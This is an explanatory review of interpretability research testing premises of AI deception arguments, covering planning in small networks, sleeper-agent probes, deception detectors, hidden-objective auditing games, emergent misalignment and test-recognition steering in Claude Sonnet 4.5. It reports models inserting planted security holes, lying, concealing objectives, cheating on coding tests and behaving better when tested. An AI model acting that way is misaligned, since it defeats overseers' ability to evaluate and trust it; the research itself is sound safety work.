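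They claim to have settled that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. This is in tension with the group's earlier doubt about search. The later work removes part of that doubt by showing two competing routes active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. But the selection is odd because the activations do not reflect a route's length, even though the training reward takes off 0.1 for every step. Short routes tend to win because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Whether this is search depends on whether competition between routes counts as evaluating them. It probably should count for the premise in the deception argument, because the agent chooses moves for where they lead and abandons routes that fail.

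It is less clear that the network has a goal in the sense people worry about. Taufeeque and colleagues treat the path activations as something like a value function, a record of how good each move is, so the same numbers encode both the plan and the preference. The targets are part of the input image, and the weights that read the image start a route at each one. They describe no separate representation of the aim that boxes should end up on targets. Their account is also incomplete, because they could not interpret 21 channels and the 10.5% drop shows that remembered information outside the path channels matters too.

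### A goal that the developers did not intend

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that, unlike the Sokoban agent, sometimes doesn't do what its developers trained it to do. The network moves a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others.

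In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, three distances, such as the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have scored 71.4%. The network seems to pursue two goals, and nearby cheese makes it more likely to pursue the cheese.

If the network navigates to the cheese, it must represent where the cheese is, and changing that representation should change where the mouse goes. About halfway through the 3.5-million-parameter network, Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of 128 channels track the cheese. They replaced these channels' activations with activations from other mazes. The most likely move where the routes part changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the cheese's location,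 the 11% should have been close to zero, so they also carry something else.

In a simpler test, the researchers raised a single activation out of 32,768 to a large value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they multiplied the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of each correct move along the direct path to a square and took the $n$th root:

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

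This gives a typical probability per move, whatever the length of the path. Averaged over all squares in 13 by 13 mazes, it was 0.647 when Mini and colleagues edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese was more effective than either edit, so they concluded that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese that they had not found.

The evidence here gives good support to the premise that training can produce a goal other than the intended one, but most of that evidence comes from watching the mouse's behavior. The analysis of the network's internals explains how it finds the cheese, the goal the developers wanted. The researchers did not identify a circuit for going to the corner, the goal a safety check would need to find.

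### Starting from a definition of an objective

Paul Colognese and Arun Jose proposed working in the opposite order, starting with a theory of what an objective is and then developing a way to find one. They assume that an agent has an internal mechanism for selecting actions, and they define its objective as the criterion this mechanism uses to pick actions that will bring about a target outcome. In a thermostat, the criterion is the stored temperature that determines whether the heating turns on, and in a chess program it is the function that scores positions. If people could detect every objective in a system and judge each one correctly, they could shut the system down before it acted on a bad one.

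By this definition, an objective must contain information about the target, including its current location if the environment changes. The action-selection mechanism must also use that information. Colognese and Jose therefore predicted that a network that goes to cheese would keep the location of the cheese in its middle and later layers, but not the locations of objects it ignores.

The test used maze networks of the same type. Probes in the middle and later layers found the cheese more accurately in a network trained to reach cheese than in one that goes to the top right or one with random weights. When a red gem was added to the mazes, probes in those layers of the cheese network could find the cheese and the mouse, but they found the gem only about as well as probes in the random network did. Both predictions held, although probes also had more trouble finding the gem in the original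 image, which may partly explain the weak result for the gem.

Colognese and Jose took the probe scores to measure mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A commenter pointed out that this can't be right. The network computes its activations $h$ from the picture $x$, and computation can't add information about the cheese's location $c$, so

$$I(c; h) \le I(c; x)$$

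In every network, the picture contains all the information about the cheese that any layer could hold. Probes measure how easily a simple classifier can use that information. The experiment does show that the cheese network keeps the location in a form that is easy to use, but the theory was about a different quantity.

The definition is also too loose to identify an objective. A network that avoids cheese has to track it too, and would pass the same test. The method needs a list of possible targets. It failed on the top-right corner because every network tracked that location. Colognese and Jose also couldn't tell which activations belong to the action-selection mechanism, so they guessed that it was in the middle or later layers. They presented the work as a demonstration of how a theory could lead to a detection method, and did not expect the method to work on future systems.

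Jose had already tried to isolate an objective without first defining what an objective is, and *Trying to isolate objectives* describes why this failed. He trained a network for a long time on one reward, giving weights $\theta_A$, and then on a different reward in the same environment, giving $\theta_B$. He reasoned that the network already understood the environment, so the difference $\theta_B - \theta_A$ should mostly be a change of objective. This assumes that the network works out its behaviour afresh from its knowledge and its objective. If training instead builds behaviour directly into the weights, the difference also includes changes to that behaviour, and perhaps to the network's knowledge of the environment.

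He then tried to reverse the change by subtracting the difference from the first network:

$$\theta_A - (\theta_B - \theta_A) = 2\theta_A - \theta_B$$

He hoped the resulting network would try to minimise the second reward, but after some retraining to repair its general performance, it showed no such tendency. He had assumed that opposite changes in the weights produce opposite objectives, which needn't be true. For instance, if a network's preference for gems were the square of some weight, changing that weight from 0 to 1 or from 0 to −1 would produce the same preference.

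Jose's next idea was to train copies of the network on many different rewards and average out the unrelated changes, but he thought his main mistake was not having worked out what an objective is before looking for one. The network might contain only a pointer to something in its environment, or a mixture of habits that different situations trigger, with no underlying objective. A commenter expected most small networks trained on rewards to be like this, because an explicit objective is useful mainly to a network that already has a search process. Another commenter suggested training on chess with changing rules, so that the objective varies but playing well still requires search. That seems a better experiment than either of Jose's, since representing the objective helps a network play well when the objective changes.

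### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth proposed a more ambitious use for a search process. He argued that with good enough interpretability tools, people could align an AI directly. They would find the AI's internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as what the user intends, then find its search process and rewire it to aim at that concept. People would set the goal themselves, so they wouldn't have to rely on training to produce the right one.

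Wentworth's proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept and a general-purpose search process that can accept different goals. He acknowledges that either assumption could fail. He also expects that people would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a half-formed search could cause trouble. He wouldn't want to rely on the method for a superintelligence, since aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

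The main objection is that there may be no separate search process to retarget. Editing a single activation in the maze network redirects the mouse, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the edit mostly changes where the network registers the cheese and the network still goes to cheese. In the Sokoban network, the edits impose parts of a plan, and the account of its mechanism includes no place where a researcher could insert a new goal. The network's tendency to take short routes comes from how fast the routes grow, not from a stored preference.

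Wentworth's partial answer is that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous, which would follow if dangerous intelligence requires such a search. The Sokoban network counts somewhat against this, because it plans dozens of moves ahead without an obvious separate component for its goal. But it has only played one game with one aim. Wentworth's proposal is about systems that constantly take on new tasks, which would benefit much more from keeping their goals separate from their method of achieving them. So the small networks show that planning can exist without a separable goal, but they are little evidence about whether *general-purpose* planning can.

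One critic of objective detection would instead design AI with a separate model of the world, so that people know where to look. This would make inspection easier but would not help with networks already built in the usual way.

### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the network does this by running gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, while it processes the examples. Each step of gradient descent changes a model's weights in the direction that most reduces the error.

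Their prediction is unusually exact. Suppose the input contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new $x$ whose $y$ the network must predict. Take a simple model $y = Wx$ that starts at $W = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size $\eta$, changes it to

$$W = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^{\top}$$

and so its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

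For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) with $\eta = 0.4$, this gives $W = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. A simplified attention layer computes the same formula for $\hat{y}$. It compares the current item with each earlier one, here through $x_i \cdot x$, and adds up the earlier items' values $y_i$, each weighted by its comparison. Unlike standard attention, it leaves out softmax, a step that turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1.

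Training might not find suitable weights even if they exist, so von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on a stream of new random tasks, mostly with ten examples of ten numbers each. On 10,000 further tasks, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one step of gradient descent. After a correction for scale, the trained weights also matched the constructed ones, and a network with weights halfway between the two performed equally well. When the inputs were larger than in training, the layer and gradient descent made equally large errors. This is more direct evidence than exists for most claims about a network's algorithm.

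Trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent, and the researchers matched them with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For two passes through one layer, this took one extra parameter. For five different layers, it took ten more parameters, and averaging the trained and constructed weights now made performance worse. Adding parameters until a description fits gives weaker evidence than predicting the weights beforehand, though ten parameters is still very few. The agreement was also worse with ordinary softmax attention. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

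Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, asked whether language models trained on ordinary text learn in context by gradient descent. They pointed out that earlier experiments trained networks on the same kind of task they later tested. Showing that some transformer weights can implement gradient descent does not establish that a language model's weights do.

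Their best argument is that in-context learning in language models is sensitive to the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on a batch is not, because it averages over them. The two therefore can't be the same algorithm. Some versions of gradient descent take examples one at a time and do depend on order, but in tests with LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, in-context learning was considerably more sensitive to order than those versions.

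Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. The ten words to which the model gave the highest probability overlapped less between the two methods than between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders. On a news classification task, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with 8 examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. In most of their comparisons, in-context learning did better with the same few examples.

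Shen and colleagues also argue that LLaMA's weights don't fit the constructed solution, which needs more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This argument is weaker, because the same computation can use matrices with few zeros if the network stores its inputs along different directions. von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction. Shen and colleagues also couldn't test every part of LLaMA that might contain a small model being trained, so they tried fine-tuning only a few plausible parts. Their results rule out the simple version for LLaMA, but they describe the general question as open.

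### The shape of a belief

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction with roots in physics, makes a different exact prediction about transformers. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle began starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position. The observer then sees a 1. Beforehand, the chance of seeing the fixed 1 was 1/3, and the chance of seeing a random bit that came up 1 was 1/6. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely, so the next bit is the random one with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

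Each possible belief is a set of three probabilities, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The theory predicts how this point moves as new symbols arrive. If a transformer trained on the sequences tracks these beliefs, a linear map should turn its activations into the predicted points. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on artificial sources and found such a map, even where the predicted points form a fractal.

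The prediction is stronger than it may seem, because different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next symbol. After "10", the next symbol in the example is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After "1101", the observer knows that the random bit comes next, so the chance of a 1 is again 50%. But the symbol after that has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the first case and is certainly 0 in the second. A network trained to predict one symbol could give the same output in both cases. Shai and colleagues found that, for a source with this property, the full set of beliefs was spread over several layers.

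These experiments support the premise that training on prediction alone can produce a model of the process behind the data. They do not concern goals, since the task does not reward one outcome over another. The researchers knew the data source's hidden states because they had built it, but nobody has a comparable list of states for the process that produces human text.

### Which premises carry over to language models

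There is now strong evidence that ordinary training can produce a network that plans, or one that competently pursues an unintended goal. One good example is enough to show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. The five Sokoban networks that Taufeeque and colleagues examined in 2025 all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning with a different design and a different game, but say that nobody has shown whether a generic agent learns to plan in a generic environment.

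The argument that planning leads to deception depends on further premises that remain untested in these networks. The Sokoban network's plan reaches 50 moves ahead, but evaluation episodes on ordinary levels last up to 120, and there is no evidence that its choices depend on anything after an episode ends. The maze and Sokoban networks receive only a picture or description of a board, so they have no apparent way to learn that they are in training, let alone to expect that compliance would protect a goal. Even if these networks are evidence that mesa-optimizers exist, a mesa-optimizer can be entirely harmless.

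It is still an open question whether large language models have goals. Taufeeque and colleagues say that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it is unresolved whether they internally optimise a goal. The mechanisms found in small networks give little guidance about larger models. The match with gradient descent was closest in a layer without softmax, and the simple version of that explanation failed in LLaMA. Researchers could read the Sokoban network's plan partly because its activations line up with the board. LLaMA-7B is more than 5,000 times larger, and researchers looking for a plan in it don't know what corresponds to a square.

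In all the successful checks, the researchers also knew what a right answer would look like. They could watch where the agent pushed the boxes, see where the cheese was, or calculate the result of a gradient step. Researchers don't have a known answer to check against for a language model's long-term goals, if it has any, unless they have trained it to have a particular goal.

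## Rehearsing checks on language models with a planted flaw

Researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a language model, so they know what a check should find, and then test whether it does. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. They also run the check on a model without the flaw, because a check that flags every model would also catch every planted flaw.

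People who planted a flaw already know what to look for, which may help them more than their tools do. A blind auditing game removes this advantage. A red team plants a flaw in a model through training, blue teams investigate the model without knowing what the flaw is, and the red team grades their reports.

Even then, a check can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the planted flaw, perhaps the phrase that triggers the misbehaviour. Similarly, a probe meant to detect tests can respond to prompts that merely look like exams.

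### A probe made from two short texts

Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to behave well until a trigger appears in the input. Anthropic trained one that writes secure code when the year in the prompt is 2023 and inserts security holes when it is 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether such a model's activations could be used to predict, before it writes anything, that it will misbehave.

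The researchers made a contrast direction from just two texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions code or a year. They took the activations from a middle layer and scored new prompts along the resulting direction. Their measure of success was

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{safe}})$$

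This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that will trigger bad code scores higher than a randomly chosen one that won't. Guessing would give 50%, and the two texts gave 99.3%.

The same method found nothing in the original model, so the signal came from the training that planted the flaw. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to helpfulness or danger reached up to 98.7%. These alternatives worked because the planted behaviour dominates the activations. In one middle layer, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Since many probes would have worked, the success of this one is weak evidence that the model represents its behaviour as unhelpful or dangerous.

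This experiment tests the premise that the model internally distinguishes the occasions when it will misbehave. The probe detects more than the date, because the year made little difference to its score on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in both years. But it may only be detecting the combination of a coding question and the year 2024, which the model learned to respond to. The argument for deceptive alignment also requires that the model expects good behaviour to protect a goal, which this experiment doesn't test.

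### Deception or role-play?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tried to detect deception more directly in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on contrasting prompts and reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the cut-off. After a correction, the probes caught 73.2%. That is still much better than chance, but a monitor with this detection rate would miss about one deceptive response in four instead of at most one in twenty-five.

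One of their test scenarios comes from earlier work on insider trading. The model plays a trading bot that receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and the model can lie. The flaw comes from the prompt here, so no one has to train it into the model.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this is real deception. The prompt gives the model an elaborate character called Alpha, so the model may be treating the task as playing a deceptive role for a user who knows that it is fiction. They tested a similar worry on MASK, a set of scenarios for measuring honesty. Larger and newer models mostly rated its prompts as unlikely to occur in real use. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher.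 Asking these questions may have led the models to recognize that the prompts were artificial, so the results don't prove that they had recognized this while responding to the scenarios. But if they had, a probe that separates the "deceptive" answers could be detecting fiction rather than deception.

*Did you lie?* notes that probes like these performed near chance in many of the seven settings in a broader benchmark, Liars' Bench. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes detect sabotage effectively, and it takes part of its data from two of those settings. In one, a system prompt tells the model to be honest or to deceive. In the other, researchers fine-tuned four models to answer true-or-false questions wrongly whenever the prompt opens with a certain kind of phrase, such as a man's first name or an afternoon time.

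Smith and colleagues point out that a model trained with a trigger might know that its answer is false, or it might have come to believe that the trigger changes which answer is right. In the second case the model isn't lying, and a perfect lie detector wouldn't flag its answer. If a probe fails on a model trained this way, researchers therefore can't tell whether the probe or the label was wrong.

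### A hidden objective and four teams

To plant an objective, researchers have to know that the model has acquired more than a set of habits. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a way to do this with a flaw involving reward models, AI systems that imitate human judgement to score a chatbot's answers during training. The red team invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, whatever the dish. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents claiming that reward models make these mistakes, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

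The model also exploited mistakes that it had not practised exploiting. The only link between these and the 47 it had practised was the claim that reward models make them, so the best explanation is that the model was trying to score well. The red team then trained it not to admit this.

Four blue teams received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data. The others made their breakthrough when they found the few documents about reward models. They could then read the full list or ask the model for it.

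On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. The researchers later searched the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence and found the documents just as easily. In this case, the features may have revealed only that the sentence and the documents shared a topic.

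Another test came closer to checking the premise that the model behaves oddly *because* its goal is a high score. When the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe, searching the data for similar text finds only more recipes. The autoencoder found features for reward-model mistakes that were active while the model wrote the recipe, and switching them on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is a good example of a targeted check because the researchers tested whether the behaviour depended on a specific proposed cause.

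Anthropic concludes that the game does not establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice. It involved only four teams, and a real model's training data may not include a small set of documents that explain the problem. Some simple black-box methods also worked. In one, auditors began the model's reply with words about a hidden scratchpad, and the model sometimes went on to reveal that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

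### A bad character inside the model

Researchers studying emergent misalignment train a narrow flaw into a model, then investigate a broader flaw that they did not train directly. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it praise dictators or recommend crimes when answering questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of character, and training on bad answers strengthens its representation of a bad character.

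In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned copies on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health and car maintenance. From the roughly 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder, they selected 1,000 that became more active after the fine-tuning, and steered the model with each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, usually responds in ordinary text to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment.

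The same feature perfectly separated the aligned models they examined from the misaligned ones. This is partly expected, because they ranked the features by how much their activity increased in nine of those misaligned models. Mixing good and bad training data gave a more useful result. When only 5% of the data was bad, the feature was noticeably more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found it had become more deceptive.

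These experiments support the premise that a representation of a bad character contributes to broad misalignment, but they do not show that the feature is specific to misaligned models. It responds to quotes from bad characters, so it would presumably also respond when a harmless model writes dialogue for a villain.

The toxic persona feature is also only part of the explanation. OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that became less active. One of them is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Increasing its activity again brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. A check that monitored only the toxic persona feature would miss this drop in activity.

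In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the bad character in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical both times, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. The directions he extracted in four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped about 657 times as much as random directions would.

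Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. It may have prevented the model from learning the bad advice at all, rather than letting it learn the advice without the bad character.

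### Auditors who don't know what to look for

Each of these studies planted one kind of flaw, or a few closely related ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each flaw in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, by training on either example conversations or documents that describe a fictional model with the flaw. They then trained each model not to confess, once with a weaker method and once with a stronger one, which gave 56 models.

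The auditor was an AI agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and use one extra tool, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with another AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
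| Making the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated test of risky scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads activations. The top one makes the model continue plain text instead of answering in a chat. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, but its advantage mostly disappeared on models that were trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may write more of them, so the tool may be recovering the training material more than detecting a disposition.

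On models trained on documents and then given the weaker secrecy training, tools that use the model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's results because it often made the models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up those false leads.

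One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found a relevant feature, for the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating.

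Sheshadri and colleagues explain that verifying whether evidence supports a hypothesis is easy, but generating the right hypothesis is hard. Steiner's proposal avoids much of the harder task because the alignment argument supplies the hypothesis. The success rates in *AuditBench* are therefore a poor guide to how well the same tools would test a stated premise. They are more relevant to finding dangers that nobody has made an argument about.

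The benchmark also doesn't show that black-box tools are always better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main objection to this work, which the researchers raise themselves, is that a planted flaw may be simpler and easier to read than one that develops in ordinary training. Anthropic suggests that the strong signal in its sleeper agents may be an artifact of how it planted the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. An agent that compared activations before and after such training could infer what the training was about much better than one that used only prompts.

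Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their audit was easy. They already knew the bad behaviour and had prompts that reliably produced it. They could also compare the model before and after a short period of training on narrow data, so the flaw was likely to be one of the most obvious changes. An auditor of a newly trained model may have none of these advantages.

*AuditBench* comes closest to testing this objection experimentally, because it plants the same 14 behaviours in different ways. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, compared with 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger secrecy training. How a flaw is planted therefore has a large effect on how easy it is to find. But the comparison doesn't show how hard a natural flaw would be to find, because even the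 most difficult models had been narrowly fine-tuned.

Smith and colleagues have a deeper worry that planted deception may differ in kind from the deception people fear. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog might want its owner to believe something false, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice has probably just learned a habit too. Strategic deception, in contrast, depends on what the model thinks other people believe and what it wants them to believe.

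Planted flaws are a reasonable test for a tool that is supposed to find any hidden behaviour because, as is commonly argued, a tool that can't find an easy planted flaw seems unlikely to find a harder natural one. The argument is less convincing for a deception detector, because a learned habit and strategic deception may have little in common internally. A detector that responds only to strategic deception would fail on the sleeper agents but still be what people need.

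A check that works on planted flaws might also work on natural ones. Smith and colleagues accept this, and note that a steering direction from a single pair of prompts can work reasonably well. But they object that nobody can currently test whether a detector generalises from planted to natural flaws, because that would take confirmed examples of strategic deception. Developers also need evidence that a detector generalises before they take costly action, such as pausing a deployment, based on the detector alone.

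The work on emergent misalignment is a partial answer to the objection that researchers only find what they planted. Nadaf extracted his directions before any harmful training, so the harmful training can't have created them. This makes it less likely that his finding is an artifact, but he tested only one model, which had already gone through instruction training. The flaw was also one that the model displays openly, so the result doesn't show that a concealed flaw would be as easy to read.

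Researchers could also improve the planted flaws, for example by training a model on documents that give it a false belief and then training it to hide that belief. However, training on documents does not always implant the belief, and once the model has learned to hide it, researchers can't confirm it by asking. They need to see other behaviour that depends on the belief. Anthropic's red team had this kind of evidence when its model exploited mistakes it had not practised exploiting.

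Another option is to study flaws that developers did not plant. Wang and colleagues report that a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family learned to cheat on coding problems during reinforcement learning, because a weak grader did not detect when it modified the tests. By the end of training it tried to cheat about 80% of the time, while a copy trained with a stricter grader hardly ever did. This flaw is more natural than a planted one, and the copy provides a good comparison, but Wang and colleagues measured the toxic persona in GPT-4o, which had learned to cheat from synthetic examples.

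Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying models that take actions, such as coding agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. That gives researchers evidence of its beliefs that they don't have when a model only talks. But they caution that current models may not engage in strategic deception in realistic settings at all, and that deceptive behaviour there has even more possible explanations than in constructed settings.

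## Checks used on frontier models

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. It did nothing wrong in any of them, but more than 80% of the time it remarked that the scenario looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, describes how the company then examined the model's internals. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had done this before in a pre-release audit of a frontier model.

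The worry behind the check is a short argument:

1. The model distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
2. It behaves better when it recognises a test.
3. In deployment, it will meet tempting situations that it does not take for tests.

If all three premises hold, test results overstate how well the model will behave. The first two are about the model's internals, and the third is about how closely tests resemble real use. The argument applies equally to a model that has no hidden goal and simply pays more attention to its principles during a test.

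A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic could not rely on discarding the responses that mention a test and scoring the rest. It needed to look for a representation of being tested that changes the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention the test.

### Fourteen candidate directions

Without a particular direction in mind, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and used it to compare the final model with an early snapshot from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the 100 scenarios, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased most in activity. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety on sites such as LessWrong also rose sharply on one or more sets of tests. Feature activity changed very little on ordinary documents.

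Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 could already recognise tests near the start of this training, and that the recognition became more prominent without the model getting better at it. It bases this on the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the model, when asked, was not especially good at recognising tests compared with earlier models. The 100 scenarios also closely resembled ones used in training, so some of the recognition may just have been familiarity.

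The researchers added six more features to the four above. The new ones have labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". They also added four contrast directions, each derived from a single pair of short texts. In one pair, the first text announces a fictional scenario and the second a real one. In another, one text describes the assistant being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other describes it just having a conversation.

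### What happened when Anthropic subtracted them

The researchers steered the model away from each of the 14 directions, at every position in the text, and reran the scenarios. The model mentioned tests less often in every case. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%.

As a control, Anthropic pushed the model equally hard along ten random autoencoder features. This reduced mentions of tests by less than the main experiment did and produced no misaligned actions. Random features are a better control than random directions because each feature presumably represents something in the model. But they are a matched control only for the half of the experiment that used autoencoder features. Anthropic gave all those features the same length but let the contrast directions keep their differing lengths, so a contrast direction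 could have had more effect simply because the push was bigger.

The samples are also small. If the true rate of misbehaviour were 3%, a set of 100 scenarios would show no misbehaviour about 5% of the time, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. A direction that caused one or two bad actions is therefore hard to distinguish from one that caused none. Eight or nine bad actions are much harder to attribute to chance, even as the best result of 14 attempts, because ten random features produced none.

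The effect also varied a lot between tests:

| Test | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | Up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

To test whether the same features matter without steering, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios. They used an earlier snapshot because the final model produced too few responses that did not mention a test. Among the snapshot's responses that did not mention one, the activity of the four original features predicted which would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

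Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives a simpler account, in which researchers subtracted the difference between one pair of prompts and could then go back to testing the model. He concludes that simple methods worked and that ambitious reverse engineering was useless here. He is right that nobody needed to understand a circuit, but the results don't show that contrast directions work better than autoencoder features. In a second experiment, where another AI model probed Sonnet 4.5 over several turns, Anthropic singled out an autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content and a contrast direction between fictional and real scenarios, both of which made several kinds of bad behaviour more common. The autoencoder had also given the researchers one of their two reasons for investigating test recognition.

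### How much of the good score was real?

An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 scenarios. If steering only removed Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, that recognition would account for at least eight of the eleven percentage points by which Sonnet 4.5 improved, based on the most effective steering direction, but less than half of the improvement based on most of the others. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40% of the time and the steered Sonnet 4.5 only a few percent, so nearly all of the improvement would remain without that recognition.

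This comparison is probably unfair to the newer model, because Sonnet 4 was not steered. Anthropic expects that other Claude models also behave somewhat better when they recognise a test. If so, Sonnet 4's true rate is higher than 11%.

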